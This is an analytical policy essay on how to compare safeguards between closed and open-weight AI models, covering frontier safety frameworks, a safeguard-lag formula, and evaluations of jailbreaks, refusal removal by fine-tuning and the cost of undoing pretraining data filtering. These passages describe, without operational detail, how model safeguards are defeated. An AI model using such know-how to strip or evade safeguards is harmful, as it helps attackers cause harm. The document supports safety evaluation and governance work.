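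This clause dates from April 2025 and is still the wording to work from, though OpenAI may change or drop it. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It still used the framework on 1 September to classify Astra as Critical in hacking, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 announcement. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described another framework, then in preparation, for the safety evidence the company should have before it continues training a model.

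The safeguards that a rival would have to match are also changing. OpenAI now monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external settings (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company with that expense has a commercial reason to use the clause when a competitor avoids the expense.

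OpenAI has detailed ideas for testing its own safeguards, such as measuring how much attackers achieve with given resources, timing how long staff take to patch a known bypass, and checking whether one person can open many accounts without detection. The framework gives no method for comparing the results with a rival's. If the rival has published its weights, the comparison is easier in one respect, because OpenAI can download the model and attack it. If the rival's model is closed, OpenAI can test its refusals but can't see how many suspicious conversations the rival's staff review.

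The promise to stay "more protective" also does little to constrain OpenAI when the rival's model is open-weight. OpenAI could stop most of its monitoring, keep a few account bans, and still have more control than a developer whose users run their own copies. The condition about overall risk would then have to provide most of the restraint. That condition matters because High covers a wide range of ability. If a rival's model barely reaches High and OpenAI's is far above it, lowering the safeguards on OpenAI's model would give attackers help they can't get from the rival's.

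### Four possible definitions

An assessor could require the open-weight model to have every measure the closed service has, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring, bans, identity checks, rate limits and patches. This is easy to check from public documents, but it doesn't show how well each measure works. A service that reviews one suspicious conversation in a thousand is listed as having monitoring, just like one that reviews them all. Every self-run copy also fails before anyone tests it, because no developer can ban its user.

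OpenAI's own rules are less rigid. The company can address a route to severe harm by showing that users can't get the dangerous help, that monitors would catch them before the harm reached an unacceptable scale, or that only trustworthy people have access. One of these claims can be enough. An open-weight model has to rely on the first, because anyone can download and run it. It could meet OpenAI's standard in principle, even though it would always fail a comparison of lists.

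Another definition compares how much effort a particular attacker needs. The assessor specifies the attacker's skills, money and time, sets a harmful task, and records what it takes to complete the task with each model. The attacker can use any method that works, such as creating new accounts and rewording prompts on a hosted service, or retraining a copy they run themselves. The same test can therefore cover both hosted and open-weight models.

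The result of an effort test depends on which attacker the assessor chooses. Tse and colleagues distinguish four types: ordinary users who rely on ready-made bypasses, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources similar to a model developer's. Because a professional team can publish an altered model, a fair test should let the ordinary user search for one. An effort test also usually stops when the attacker succeeds, so it doesn't measure how long the bypass keeps working or how many other people use it.

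A comparison of residual risk is meant to include those later effects. It estimates how much harm remains likely with all the safeguards in place, which is closest to what the public needs to know. It is also the hardest to check, because the assessor has to estimate how many people want to cause harm, how many of them would get help, and how often the help would make a difference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, acknowledges that most risk estimates for advanced AI are qualitative, and that the numerical ones often come from experts' opinions instead of historical data. A precise-looking figure can therefore easily hide how much of it is guesswork. Tse and colleagues expect even wider uncertainty for open-weight models, because the estimate depends on whether safety training survives further training by users.

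The remaining definition uses marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. An assessor sets a limit on the added risk and accepts any release that stays below it. Citing *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Tse and colleagues say that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible. Anyone can gather some of the evidence by running the same tests on the new model and existing ones, although Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. But a model with no safeguards can pass if equally dangerous models are already available.

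### One pair of models, different verdicts

Two hypothetical models, Cedar and Oak, show how much the choice of definition matters. Cedar is closed and Oak is open-weight, and they are equally good at hacking when their safeguards are off. Cedar is already on the market, and its operator uses all the safeguards described in the previous sections. Oak's only safeguard is its refusals, which are much harder to remove than those of any real open-weight model. A skilled team needs 100 hours to get lasting help from either one.

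Suppose 100 criminal groups a year want help with attacks on hospitals, and ten of them have the skill and patience to spend those 100 hours. Help from either model gives a group a 2% chance of carrying out an attack that it couldn't have managed otherwise. Ten groups get help from Cedar, which leads to an average of 0.2 extra attacks a year, or one every five years. With Oak, the first group to succeed publishes its altered copy, and 90 groups use it, which leads to an average of 1.8 extra attacks a year.

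For the marginal-risk test, suppose the assessor allows a release to add at most 0.25 attacks a year. If Cedar is the only comparable model available, Oak raises the number of groups with help from ten to 90 and adds 1.6 attacks a year. But suppose another open-weight model, Elm, is just as capable and already circulates without refusals. With Elm and Cedar available, 85 groups already have help, so Oak helps only five more and adds 0.1 attacks a year.

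| What the assessor compares | Result | Does Oak pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of measures | Oak has no monitoring, bans, identity checks, rate limits or enforced patches | No |
| A skilled team's effort | 100 hours for each model | Yes |
| Residual risk | 1.8 extra attacks a year with Oak, 0.2 with Cedar | No |
| Marginal risk without Elm | Oak adds 1.6 attacks a year | No |
| Marginal risk with Elm available | Oak adds 0.1 attacks a year | Yes |

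Oak passes the effort test but fails on residual risk because one team's 100 hours of work serves 90 groups. A group that gets past Cedar's safeguards may lose its account, and the operator may patch the bypass before others can use it. An assessor could account for this difference by measuring how much effort the last group to get help needs, as well as the first, since on Oak the last group needs only a download.

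The marginal-risk verdict changes when Elm appears, even though Oak's safeguards stay the same, so marginal risk is a poor definition of comparable safeguards. It is still useful to someone deciding whether to publish a model, because it helps show whether withholding the model would prevent much harm. Whether an open-weight model is as well protected as a hosted one depends on the residual risk. Effort tests are the best available evidence of that risk, and the list of measures can explain any difference between the two models.

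An open-weight model can also meet a standard based on residual risk. If Oak's help gave each group a 0.22% chance of an extra attack instead of 2%, Oak would cause about 0.2 extra attacks a year, the same as Cedar. A weaker open-weight model can therefore be as safe as a stronger hosted one, even though it lacks most of the hosted model's safeguards.

### What happens when the baseline moves

A model's marginal risk depends on what else is available, so the order of releases can determine whether it passes a marginal-risk test. If the developers of Elm and Oak release their models a month apart, the later model may pass a test that the earlier one would have failed. If both developers are about to release, each can argue that the other's model will make its own release harmless.

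The Frontier Model Forum describes two broad ways to set a baseline. A developer can fix the standard at a certain date and never adjust it, or it can measure the risk a model adds to the current situation. The forum warns that current-situation baselines can lead to "risk creep", the same build-up of small increases that Tse and colleagues warn about. An irresponsible developer can also shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model. But the forum also objects that fixed standards could handicap a careful developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards, and that they ignore changes in the world unrelated to AI.

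Against a fixed baseline from before any of these models existed, Oak fails because criminals would use it and similar models for 1.8 extra attacks a year. But withholding Oak would prevent only 0.1 of those attacks, because Elm and Cedar already account for the other 1.7. Against the current situation, Oak adds only 0.1 attacks a year, but that figure doesn't show that the total is already several times the limit. Publishing both figures would let readers see whether a release is the main problem or a small addition to it.

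OpenAI mixes the two approaches. It rates a model High in biology and chemistry if the model gives beginners meaningful help in making known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline stays the same when rivals release better models. But the company's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends whether to deploy a model, also considers the risk from other companies' dangerous models and any public evidence of those companies' safeguards. The "comparable safeguards" clause then allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in response, so a model can keep its High rating while its safeguards weaken.

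In the imagined pair, 90 of the 100 groups have help once Oak is public. If Cedar's operator then removed all its safeguards, at most ten more groups would get help, which would add at most 0.2 attacks a year. The operator could argue that this wasn't a meaningful increase. But the calculation fails if Cedar can do something that Oak can't. An operator who argues this should therefore have to compare the models on the tasks that the safeguards cover, not only show that both are rated High.

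Several of the member policies that the Frontier Model Forum surveyed considered what other developers do. Anthropic assessed a model, before safeguards, against a fixed 2023 baseline, but could reconsider its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous abilities without equivalent measures. In that case, Anthropic promised to stay more conservative than that developer, as OpenAI also promises, and to push for regulation. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Google argued that some safeguards have much less social value "if not broadly applied" and made its adoption of them partly dependent on the rest of the industry. Microsoft measured a new model's added ability against tools that included existing open-weight models.

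The forum suggests that developers could agree to keep their standards as strict as the industry's current baseline and share enough information for others to verify this. This would help if the baseline came from well-protected services, but if it included open-weight models without refusals, a developer could meet it with very little protection.

Another mistake is to use a closed model's full ability as the baseline for an open-weight model, which makes the open release look safer than it is. Oak looks no more dangerous than Cedar on a capability test, but criminals can't use Cedar freely. If Elm isn't on the market, publishing Oak raises the number of groups with help from ten to 90. A fair baseline is what attackers can get from Cedar with its safeguards on. The stronger those safeguards are, the larger the error from using Cedar's full ability instead.

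### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

Tse and colleagues have written the most detailed attempt to adapt a developer's risk rules to open weights. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, wrote the framework with Z.ai. It adapts an earlier framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab and keeps the same six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing risks, evaluating them, reducing them and governing the whole process. Many of the earlier protocols assume that the developer still controls the model after release. The table shows the main ones that fail for open weights and what Tse and colleagues recommend instead.

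| Earlier protocol | Why it fails for open weights | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Check customers and filter requests through an API | People can run the model without the developer's API | Filter training data, make refusals harder to remove, and rely on hosts and download sites |
| Monitor use after release | No central point sees all use | Watch for abuse of similar hosted models, monitor public variants and share warnings |
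| Roll back a dangerous release | Nobody can recall the copies | Test and stage the release first, then rely on others to limit the harm |
| Test the model as the provider will run it | Users can alter it | Test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make |
| Use internal committees and lines of responsibility | They have no authority over people who modify the model | Set up similar processes at hosts, adapters and application developers |

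The replacements mostly take effect before release or depend on other people's cooperation. Monitoring a similar hosted model for abuse, for instance, may reveal a new attack method, but not who is using it on a self-run copy. Tse and colleagues accept that such indirect monitoring doesn't close the gap.

The framework covers only open-weight models whose abilities in dangerous areas are close to the frontier, to avoid burdening the many weaker ones. It addresses misuse and accidents but not the danger that people lose control of an AI system. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes that danger worse.

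To set a threshold, they consider together where people will run the model, who might use it to cause harm, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three create more risk than society can absorb. Society's defences can improve, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year could become acceptable later, as Thinking Machines also argued.

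This approach is harder to apply across countries because a developer can limit a hosted model to places that are ready for it, but can't control where published weights are used. A developer that judges the risk by the defences of a rich country with good hospitals and security teams may underestimate the harm elsewhere.

The lower misuse threshold that Tse and colleagues propose for open-weight models fits the residual-risk definition well, because less dangerous abilities can offset weaker control. But they give no figure for the threshold, recommending an overall judgment instead. In the imagined example, Oak would need to be about nine times less likely than Cedar to make a difference to each group. Benchmark scores don't translate directly into such a probability, so a developer would still need evidence of how much the model helps real attackers.

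The framework then sorts models into three zones. A green model's risk remains broadly acceptable even after someone removes its refusals or retrains it for harm, so the developer can publish the weights. The yellow and red zones correspond to the staged and suspended releases described in the previous section. The yellow zone is the most difficult for open weights, because many of the restrictions that make a yellow model tolerable no longer apply once the full weights are published. Before publishing them, the developer should therefore show that the model would still be tolerable without those restrictions.

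Testing has to change for the same reason. Tse and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't simply reuse evaluations designed for closed models, citing *Open Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a June 2026 paper by Paskov, Rodriguez, Dev and Casper. Nobody can recall published weights, so wrongly deciding to publish is worse than wrongly deciding to wait. Tse and colleagues want developers to attack the weights directly, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did, and give auditors full access to them. They also want new tests whenever the training, tools or release method changes.

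These tests should compare the dangerous abilities of the intact model with those of a version with its safeguards removed. Research cited by Tse and colleagues found that the gap between the two widens as models get larger, so a developer that tests only the intact version may underestimate the dangerous abilities of its largest releases the most.

They also match the strictness of testing to a model's ability relative to the best closed models. A release above that level needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A release at that level needs standard evaluations and shared safety guidance, and one well below it needs only lighter measures. This is a sensible way to allocate effort, but it compares raw ability, which can lead to the mistake of treating Cedar as freely available to criminals. A model well below that level could still be the most dangerous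 one that criminals can use without supervision.

Z.ai has a commercial interest in these rules because it publishes open-weight models, including some that the framework would cover. Three of the eight named contributors work there, and the framework presents the company's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. The lighter treatment of models below the frontier would benefit a company in Z.ai's position, while the lower danger threshold would restrict it. But the framework gives no figure for that threshold, which leaves Z.ai largely free to decide whether its own models cross it.

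### How Meta and the European Union handle the comparison

Meta publishes the weights of some models and keeps others closed, so its rules have to work for both kinds of release. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version appeared in April 2026, Meta starts by choosing a "reference class" of models with comparable expected ability, intended use, computing needs and planned type of release. It tests these models as well as its own and promises to publish the results together, including how often each model refuses dangerous requests. That would give readers a direct comparison, which OpenAI's clause doesn't require, but resembling the reference class doesn't make a model safe if the whole class is poorly protected.

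If releasing a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, Meta must first show that safeguards reduce the risk to its "moderate or lower" level, even if the model resembles others. This requirement applies to both open and closed releases. For a closed model, Meta considers attackers who try the best known bypasses through an API, and for open weights it also considers attackers who train the model further. This comes close to the residual-risk definition, since the developer has to achieve the same result against the attackers that each type of release makes possible.

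The second version also moved away from marginal risk. Meta previously asked mainly whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Oak could have passed that test because Elm enables the same attacks. Meta now asks mainly whether the model would "substantially contribute", which it defines as being a material factor, so Elm's existence is no longer enough for Oak to pass. Meta also now decides which catastrophes to consider by asking what people could do without general-purpose AI, whereas the earlier version, according to the Frontier Model Forum, counted other advanced models among the existing tools.

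At the same time, Meta relaxed the consequences of crossing a threshold. Its instruction for models at the High level used to be "Do not release", but it can now deploy them with sufficient safeguards. At the Critical level, the instruction changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". More models may reach a threshold, but reaching one no longer automatically blocks a release. Whether Meta releases a model now depends on how strictly it tests the safeguards.

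Meta might accept, for example, a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a set of questions that could support biological weapons development, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks. It may demand more where the release creates greater risk. A hosted service that barely reached 40% could still ban some of the people who got through, so equal scores wouldn't mean equal residual risk. This is a good reason to demand a higher score from open-weight models, and to measure it after retraining the model as an attacker would.

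The European Union's code of practice focuses more on who is responsible. Tse and colleagues summarize it as requiring providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk to evaluate them, test them against attacks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, abilities or systemic risk. A company that strips Oak's refusals and sells the result might therefore take on a provider's duties, but an anonymous group that did the same would be hard to find.

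OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act. The company's separate Preparedness Framework describes its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. If a rival published a dangerous model, the "comparable safeguards" clause could let OpenAI relax those voluntary practices, but not its legal duties.

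## Measuring the safeguard lag where one exists

An assessor who has chosen a definition of "comparable" can test which models meet it and, for some safeguards, work out how long open-weight models took to catch up. This safeguard lag is different from the capability lag, the time open-weight models take to match closed ones in ability, which is often quoted as a few months in discussions of open weights. The safeguard lag can be much longer, and for some safeguards it can't be defined.

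### One formula and three outcomes

To calculate a safeguard lag, the assessor chooses a level of ability, c, and a safeguard test, s. The lag is then:

L(c, s) = (date an open-weight model of ability c first passes s) − (date a closed-weight model of ability c first passes s)

The ability might be completing a certain simulated cyberattack, and the test might be refusing 95% of a fixed list of malicious requests. Both models must have ability c because weak models pass some tests without any safeguards. For example, a model that knows no chemistry can't provide a recipe for nerve gas, whether or not it has been trained to refuse.

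If a closed model and an open-weight model have both passed the test, the lag is the time between the two dates. If only a closed model has passed, the result is "not yet", and the assessor knows only that the lag is longer than the time since that model passed. If nobody can run the test on a self-run copy, the lag is undefined. The table shows one example of each case, with invented tests and dates.

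| Test for models of ability c | First closed model passes | First open-weight model passes | Lag on 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, as released, refuses 95% of openly malicious requests | 1 January 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 5 months |
| A skilled team using any method must spend over $10,000 to get lasting help | 1 March 2026 | Not yet | More than 7 months |
| The operator bans a user within a day of confirming misuse | 1 February 2026 | Nobody can ban the user of a self-run copy | No value |

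If no open-weight model passes by 1 January 2027, the lag of "more than 7 months" becomes "more than 10 months". The increase doesn't mean that open-weight models have got worse, or show whether one will ever pass. But the assessor still has to include such results in any summary. Averaging only the tests with a measured lag would give five months here and leave out the $10,000 test, on which open-weight models are further behind.

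The ban's lag can't be measured for self-run copies, but it can be for a hosted open-weight model. If a hosting company first met the one-day standard on 1 May 2026, its service was three months behind the closed one.

The formula also uses the first closed model to pass, which may be far better protected than most others. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal bypasses in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. A careless closed developer can therefore have a safeguard lag too, which an assessor could calculate by replacing the open-weight dates with that developer's.

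### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the capability lag in hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, breaking weak encryption and working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited apprentices, 19 suited practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and eight suited experts with more than ten. AISI has 96 such tasks but used only these 70 so that it could compare the results with earlier results.

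Each model had five attempts at every task. For each open-weight model, the institute looked for earlier closed models with similar results and compared the release dates. GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

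The institute also used longer simulated attacks. In one, a model has to break into a corporate network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. Combining these results, the institute put the lag at four to seven months. In its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

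The seven-month end of the range is less certain because the institute has few long simulations. A model may also stall in these simulations because it loses track of a long task, not because it lacks hacking skill. The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack. The institute didn't tune its setup to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that the result couldn't predict how soon open-weight models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in April 2026.

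Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of Anthropic's 410 ExploitBench runs, compared with 56 for Mythos. If Anthropic used the April version of Mythos, GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on this benchmark within about five months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in showing that open-weight models are dangerous. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did far worse in Anthropic's tests, so the short lag applies to the leading open-weight model, not to open-weight models in general.

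The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used another method in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It placed models and tasks on a single scale. If θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty, CAISI assumes that the model completes the task with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. It used 35 models and 15 benchmarks to estimate overall ability. This method helps measure a safeguard lag because it turns "ability c" into a number that an assessor can hold fixed.

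On CAISI's scales, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking, which gives a lag of four months, as in AISI's short tasks. In overall ability it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Because the lag depends on the capability measured, an assessor studying safeguards against hacking should use the hacking lag, and should prefer independent tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a software test that the developers hadn't seen.

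### Why a capability lag is not a safeguard lag

Suppose open-weight models reach ability c a certain number of months, K, after closed ones. K is the capability lag. Closed developers need a further D_closed months after reaching that ability before one of their models passes the safeguard test, and open-weight developers need D_open months after they reach it. The safeguard lag is then:

L = K + D_open − D_closed

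If K is five months, and closed developers pass two months after reaching the ability while open-weight developers pass twelve months after reaching it, the safeguard lag is 5 + 12 − 2 = 15 months. If open-weight developers pass as soon as they reach the ability, the lag is three months. If they never pass, the lag has no upper limit, even if they reach the ability only a week after the closed developers.

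AISI's study measured only K. It recorded whether models completed hacking tasks, and the models' safeguards hardly interfered. A capability test works the same way on any copy of a model. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, for example, used a self-hosted copy, on which a test of bans or monitoring wouldn't work.

A developer can also catch up in ability without catching up in safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them. "Four to seven months behind" is therefore not a forecast of when open-weight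 models will be as well protected as today's closed ones.

Defenders can still use the capability lag to judge when to expect trouble, because attackers can download an open-weight model of ability c after K months, whether or not it passes any safeguard test. For the last 12 months of the 15-month safeguard lag in the example, attackers would have had an open-weight model that fails the test, and they could keep using it afterwards.

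### Which requests GLM-5.2 refused

Two evaluations of GLM-5.2's refusals seem to conflict. The Next Web reported that the model refused none of the tasks it was given by the nonprofit SaferAI, which included offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and dangerous uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. However, CAISI described GLM-5.2's safeguards as mixed, and the model refused most requests on one of CAISI's tests.

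Much of the difference comes from how the evaluators worded the tasks. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious or unauthorized purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known bypasses. The bypasses often made its answers less detailed, so those answers could be of little use.

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without giving a malicious reason. The model refused none, although each task could run for up to 300 turns. SaferAI's hacking result was similar. The model seems to have learned to recognize stated criminal intent, which a criminal can leave out, but not to withhold the skill itself.

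The two results are harder to reconcile in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models it tested but less often than the other Chinese models. SaferAI's tasks may have looked more like ordinary research, as many dual-use questions do. CAISI keeps its questions private and graded the answers for compliance and detail, not correctness, so outsiders can't check how much the answers would have helped a wrongdoer.

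The evaluators may also have tested different things. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers without a filter, to match how a self-run copy would work. It warns that results from Z.ai's API, which it didn't use, might differ. It tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers get. This comparison is realistic from an attacker's point of view, but it can't show whether Claude's training is better than GLM's, because filters also protected Claude.

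The Next Web didn't report whether SaferAI ran its own copy or used Z.ai's API. If it used the API, the result reflects Z.ai's service as well as the weights. Z.ai could have made that service stricter by putting a classifier between its customers and the model, an option Anthropic also had. In the same week as SaferAI's result, the French company Mistral published Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against written rules. Two months after releasing GLM-5.2, Z.ai limited early access to GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, according to Axios, so it was able to restrict a service when it wanted to.

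If Z.ai's service answers requests that Claude's service blocks, the safeguard lag for that test is "not yet". Z.ai could end the lag by adding a filter to its service, even though the model's weights are public.

The result also depends heavily on whether testers may alter the weights. Tom's Hardware reported that, in Anthropic's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as released refused about as often as Anthropic's own models, but only 6% of the time after Anthropic removed its guardrails. An assessor who tested only the released form would find that Z.ai's safeguards had caught up with Anthropic's.

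### How long in-weight safeguards last

The more informative tests of a self-run copy start by trying to undo its safeguards. Qi, Wei and colleagues warned in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that such tests may make a defence look more durable than it is. A defence that withstands the attacks its designers tried may fail when someone changes the attack slightly. The date on which an open-weight model first passes a tampering test is therefore provisional. If a later attack breaks the safeguard with little effort, a lag that had been recorded as five months has not yet ended.

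The *Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) is free software for comparing what a model will do before and after someone removes its refusals. Its developers tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models and found that the difference grew with model size.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data leaves less for such an attack to expose. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), AISI, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford filtered out text on dual-use biology. Their models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Most defences added after training fail within a few hundred steps.

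*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a 10,000-step attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter model would take about ten hours on a single H200, a data-centre processor, or $50 at $5 an hour. It puts the cost of reversing the safeguard at less than $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable training data and knows how to use it.

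Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, then tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins much as a chatbot learns from text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and the models are small enough to train and modify cheaply. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on the full data and others on data without viral proteins.

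Filtering worked well until someone tried to reverse it. The researchers measured how closely each model's predictions about mutations agreed with laboratory results, on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Filtering lowered the largest model's score on viral proteins by 0.124 on average, while its predictions for other proteins hardly changed. Larger models also lost more. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only about 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins (plausible range 13% to 60%), but 99% as much on other proteins.

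The average also hides differences between virus families. Most of the drop in performance came from one family, the retroviruses, and predictions for some other families barely worsened. A developer who reported only the average could give the impression that the filter protected equally against every virus.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out, which almost entirely restored the lost performance. Fine-tuning the largest model cost the most, at $47 to $79 for 12 to 20 hours on an H100 processor. AISI calls the result "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". The study measured how well models predict the properties of proteins, not whether someone could use them to cause harm. It also tried only one kind of attack, and the researchers think cheaper ones may exist.

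Larger models took more compute to recover, so filtering might become a bigger obstacle for much larger models. The largest model had 4.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and needed about three to six times as much compute. If compute kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model as large as GLM-5.3 would cost roughly $12,000 to $20,000. GLM-5.3 is far larger than any model Maiwald and colleagues tested, though, and the trend may not hold. They also found that larger models needed a greater share of the original amount of training data to recover, which conflicts with Rathi and Radford's 2026 finding for language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

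Another method concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for trusted users. Roland and colleagues tested this method in 2026 on language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

None of these experiments establishes the open-weight date in the lag formula for today's strongest models. The model in *Deep Ignorance* is about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3 and far less capable. The experiments do show that filtering can raise the cost of misuse, and developers can repeat them on larger models. But even the small filtered models would fail a test that requires the attacker to spend more than $100, unless data and skilled labour brought the total above that amount.

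### How long experts need to bypass a closed model

For closed models, AISI measures how long experts have to work to find a universal bypass. The experts succeed when the model's answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. By December 2025, they had found such a bypass for every system they tested.

AISI compared the safeguards of two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert got past one model's safeguards in ten minutes with a method that was already public. Getting past the other's took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than the expert did.

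AISI often found a model's safeguards much easier to bypass in other subjects than in biology, which is among the most heavily defended. Simple, widely known methods also bypassed the safeguards of some recent closed models. Experts broke open-weight models much faster than the best-defended closed models, but in about the same time as the less well-defended ones. The operator of a closed model could still patch the bypass afterwards.

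These figures give a rough lower bound on one safeguard lag. A model passes if an expert needs at least seven hours to find a universal bypass for biological misuse. AISI's report covers models up to October 2025, so a closed model had passed by then. If no open-weight model of equal ability has passed since, the lag is already at least a year. It is probably still growing, because someone with the weights can easily remove the refusals instead of searching for a bypass. An open-weight model trained on filtered data might do better, since prompting can't extract knowledge that the model lacks. The attacker would then have to supply the missing knowledge or retrain the model, and the relevant measure would change from an expert's hours to the cost of training.

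### Why hours and training steps don't convert

An expert's seven hours include the search for a method, including failed attempts. The 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* count only the computation after someone has chosen a method and prepared the data. A fine-tuning run that finishes overnight may take days to prepare, so neither the number of steps nor the person's hours alone measures the total effort.

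Even counts of training steps may not be comparable. The *Deep Ignorance* attack used about 30,000 tokens per step, while Maiwald and colleagues used about 262,000, nearly nine times as many. Each token also takes more computing on a larger model, about six operations per parameter by a common rule of thumb. By that rule, the attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter language model took about 13 × 10^18 operations, and restoring the largest protein model took 14 to 24 × 10^18. The two safeguards therefore took similar amounts of computing to undo.

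Money and skilled time together could cover both kinds of attack:

cost = (skilled hours × hourly rate) + computing + data + accounts and identities

Suppose skilled work costs $150 an hour. Seven hours on a closed service, plus $200 for replacement accounts, would cost $1,250. Undoing the filtering of an open-weight model might cost $79 in computing, plus the skilled hours needed to find the data and set up the training. Five hours would bring the total to $829, making the open-weight model cheaper to misuse, while 20 hours would bring it to $3,079, making the closed model cheaper. The ranking therefore depends on those hours, which Maiwald and colleagues left out of their estimate. The omission is reasonable because most of the relevant protein data is public, but they note that other kinds of data may be much harder to find.

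The number of skilled hours an attacker needs is also likely to fall. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering slows or deters attackers instead of blocking them, and that language models can help people remove safeguards from biological models. A beginner with a good coding assistant may soon be able to do work that once required a specialist. An assessor therefore has to state which AI tools the attackers could use.

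It would be better to report hours and money separately than to publish only the total, because two groups facing the same total could have very different chances of success. A student may have 100 free hours but not $10,000, while a criminal gang may have the money but struggle to find a biologist willing to work for it.

### What a common test would need

AISI and Maiwald and colleagues already judge success similarly. AISI's experts succeed if they get answers about as accurate as those of an unprotected model of similar ability. Maiwald and colleagues consider a protein model recovered when it performs as well as models trained on the full data. A common test could apply this standard to both hosted and self-run models, using the same harmful tasks.

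Measuring the safeguard lag for a filtered model requires comparing it with an otherwise identical unfiltered one. Maiwald and colleagues could train both versions because their models were small. Outside testers can't afford to train a model the size of GLM-5.3, so they would need the developer to train a second version or agree on a substitute, such as another model of similar general ability.

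The test would also need several teams of similar skill for each model. AISI's factor of 40 compares one pair of models, and one expert's lucky guess could change such a result greatly. Each team should be free to choose its own attack, since Qi and colleagues showed what can happen when defenders choose it. If a team gives up after 40 hours, the testers should record "more than 40 hours" and keep that result, for the same reason that a summary of lags should include "not yet".

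The teams should have to finish a project, not just get one answer. Suppose each bypass takes seven hours to find and the operator closes it after three days. A 30-day project on a hosted service could then need ten bypasses and 70 hours of skilled work. A team running its own copy would remove the safeguards only once. The testers would also have to leave bans and identity checks switched on, or they would be measuring the closed model without some of its main protections.

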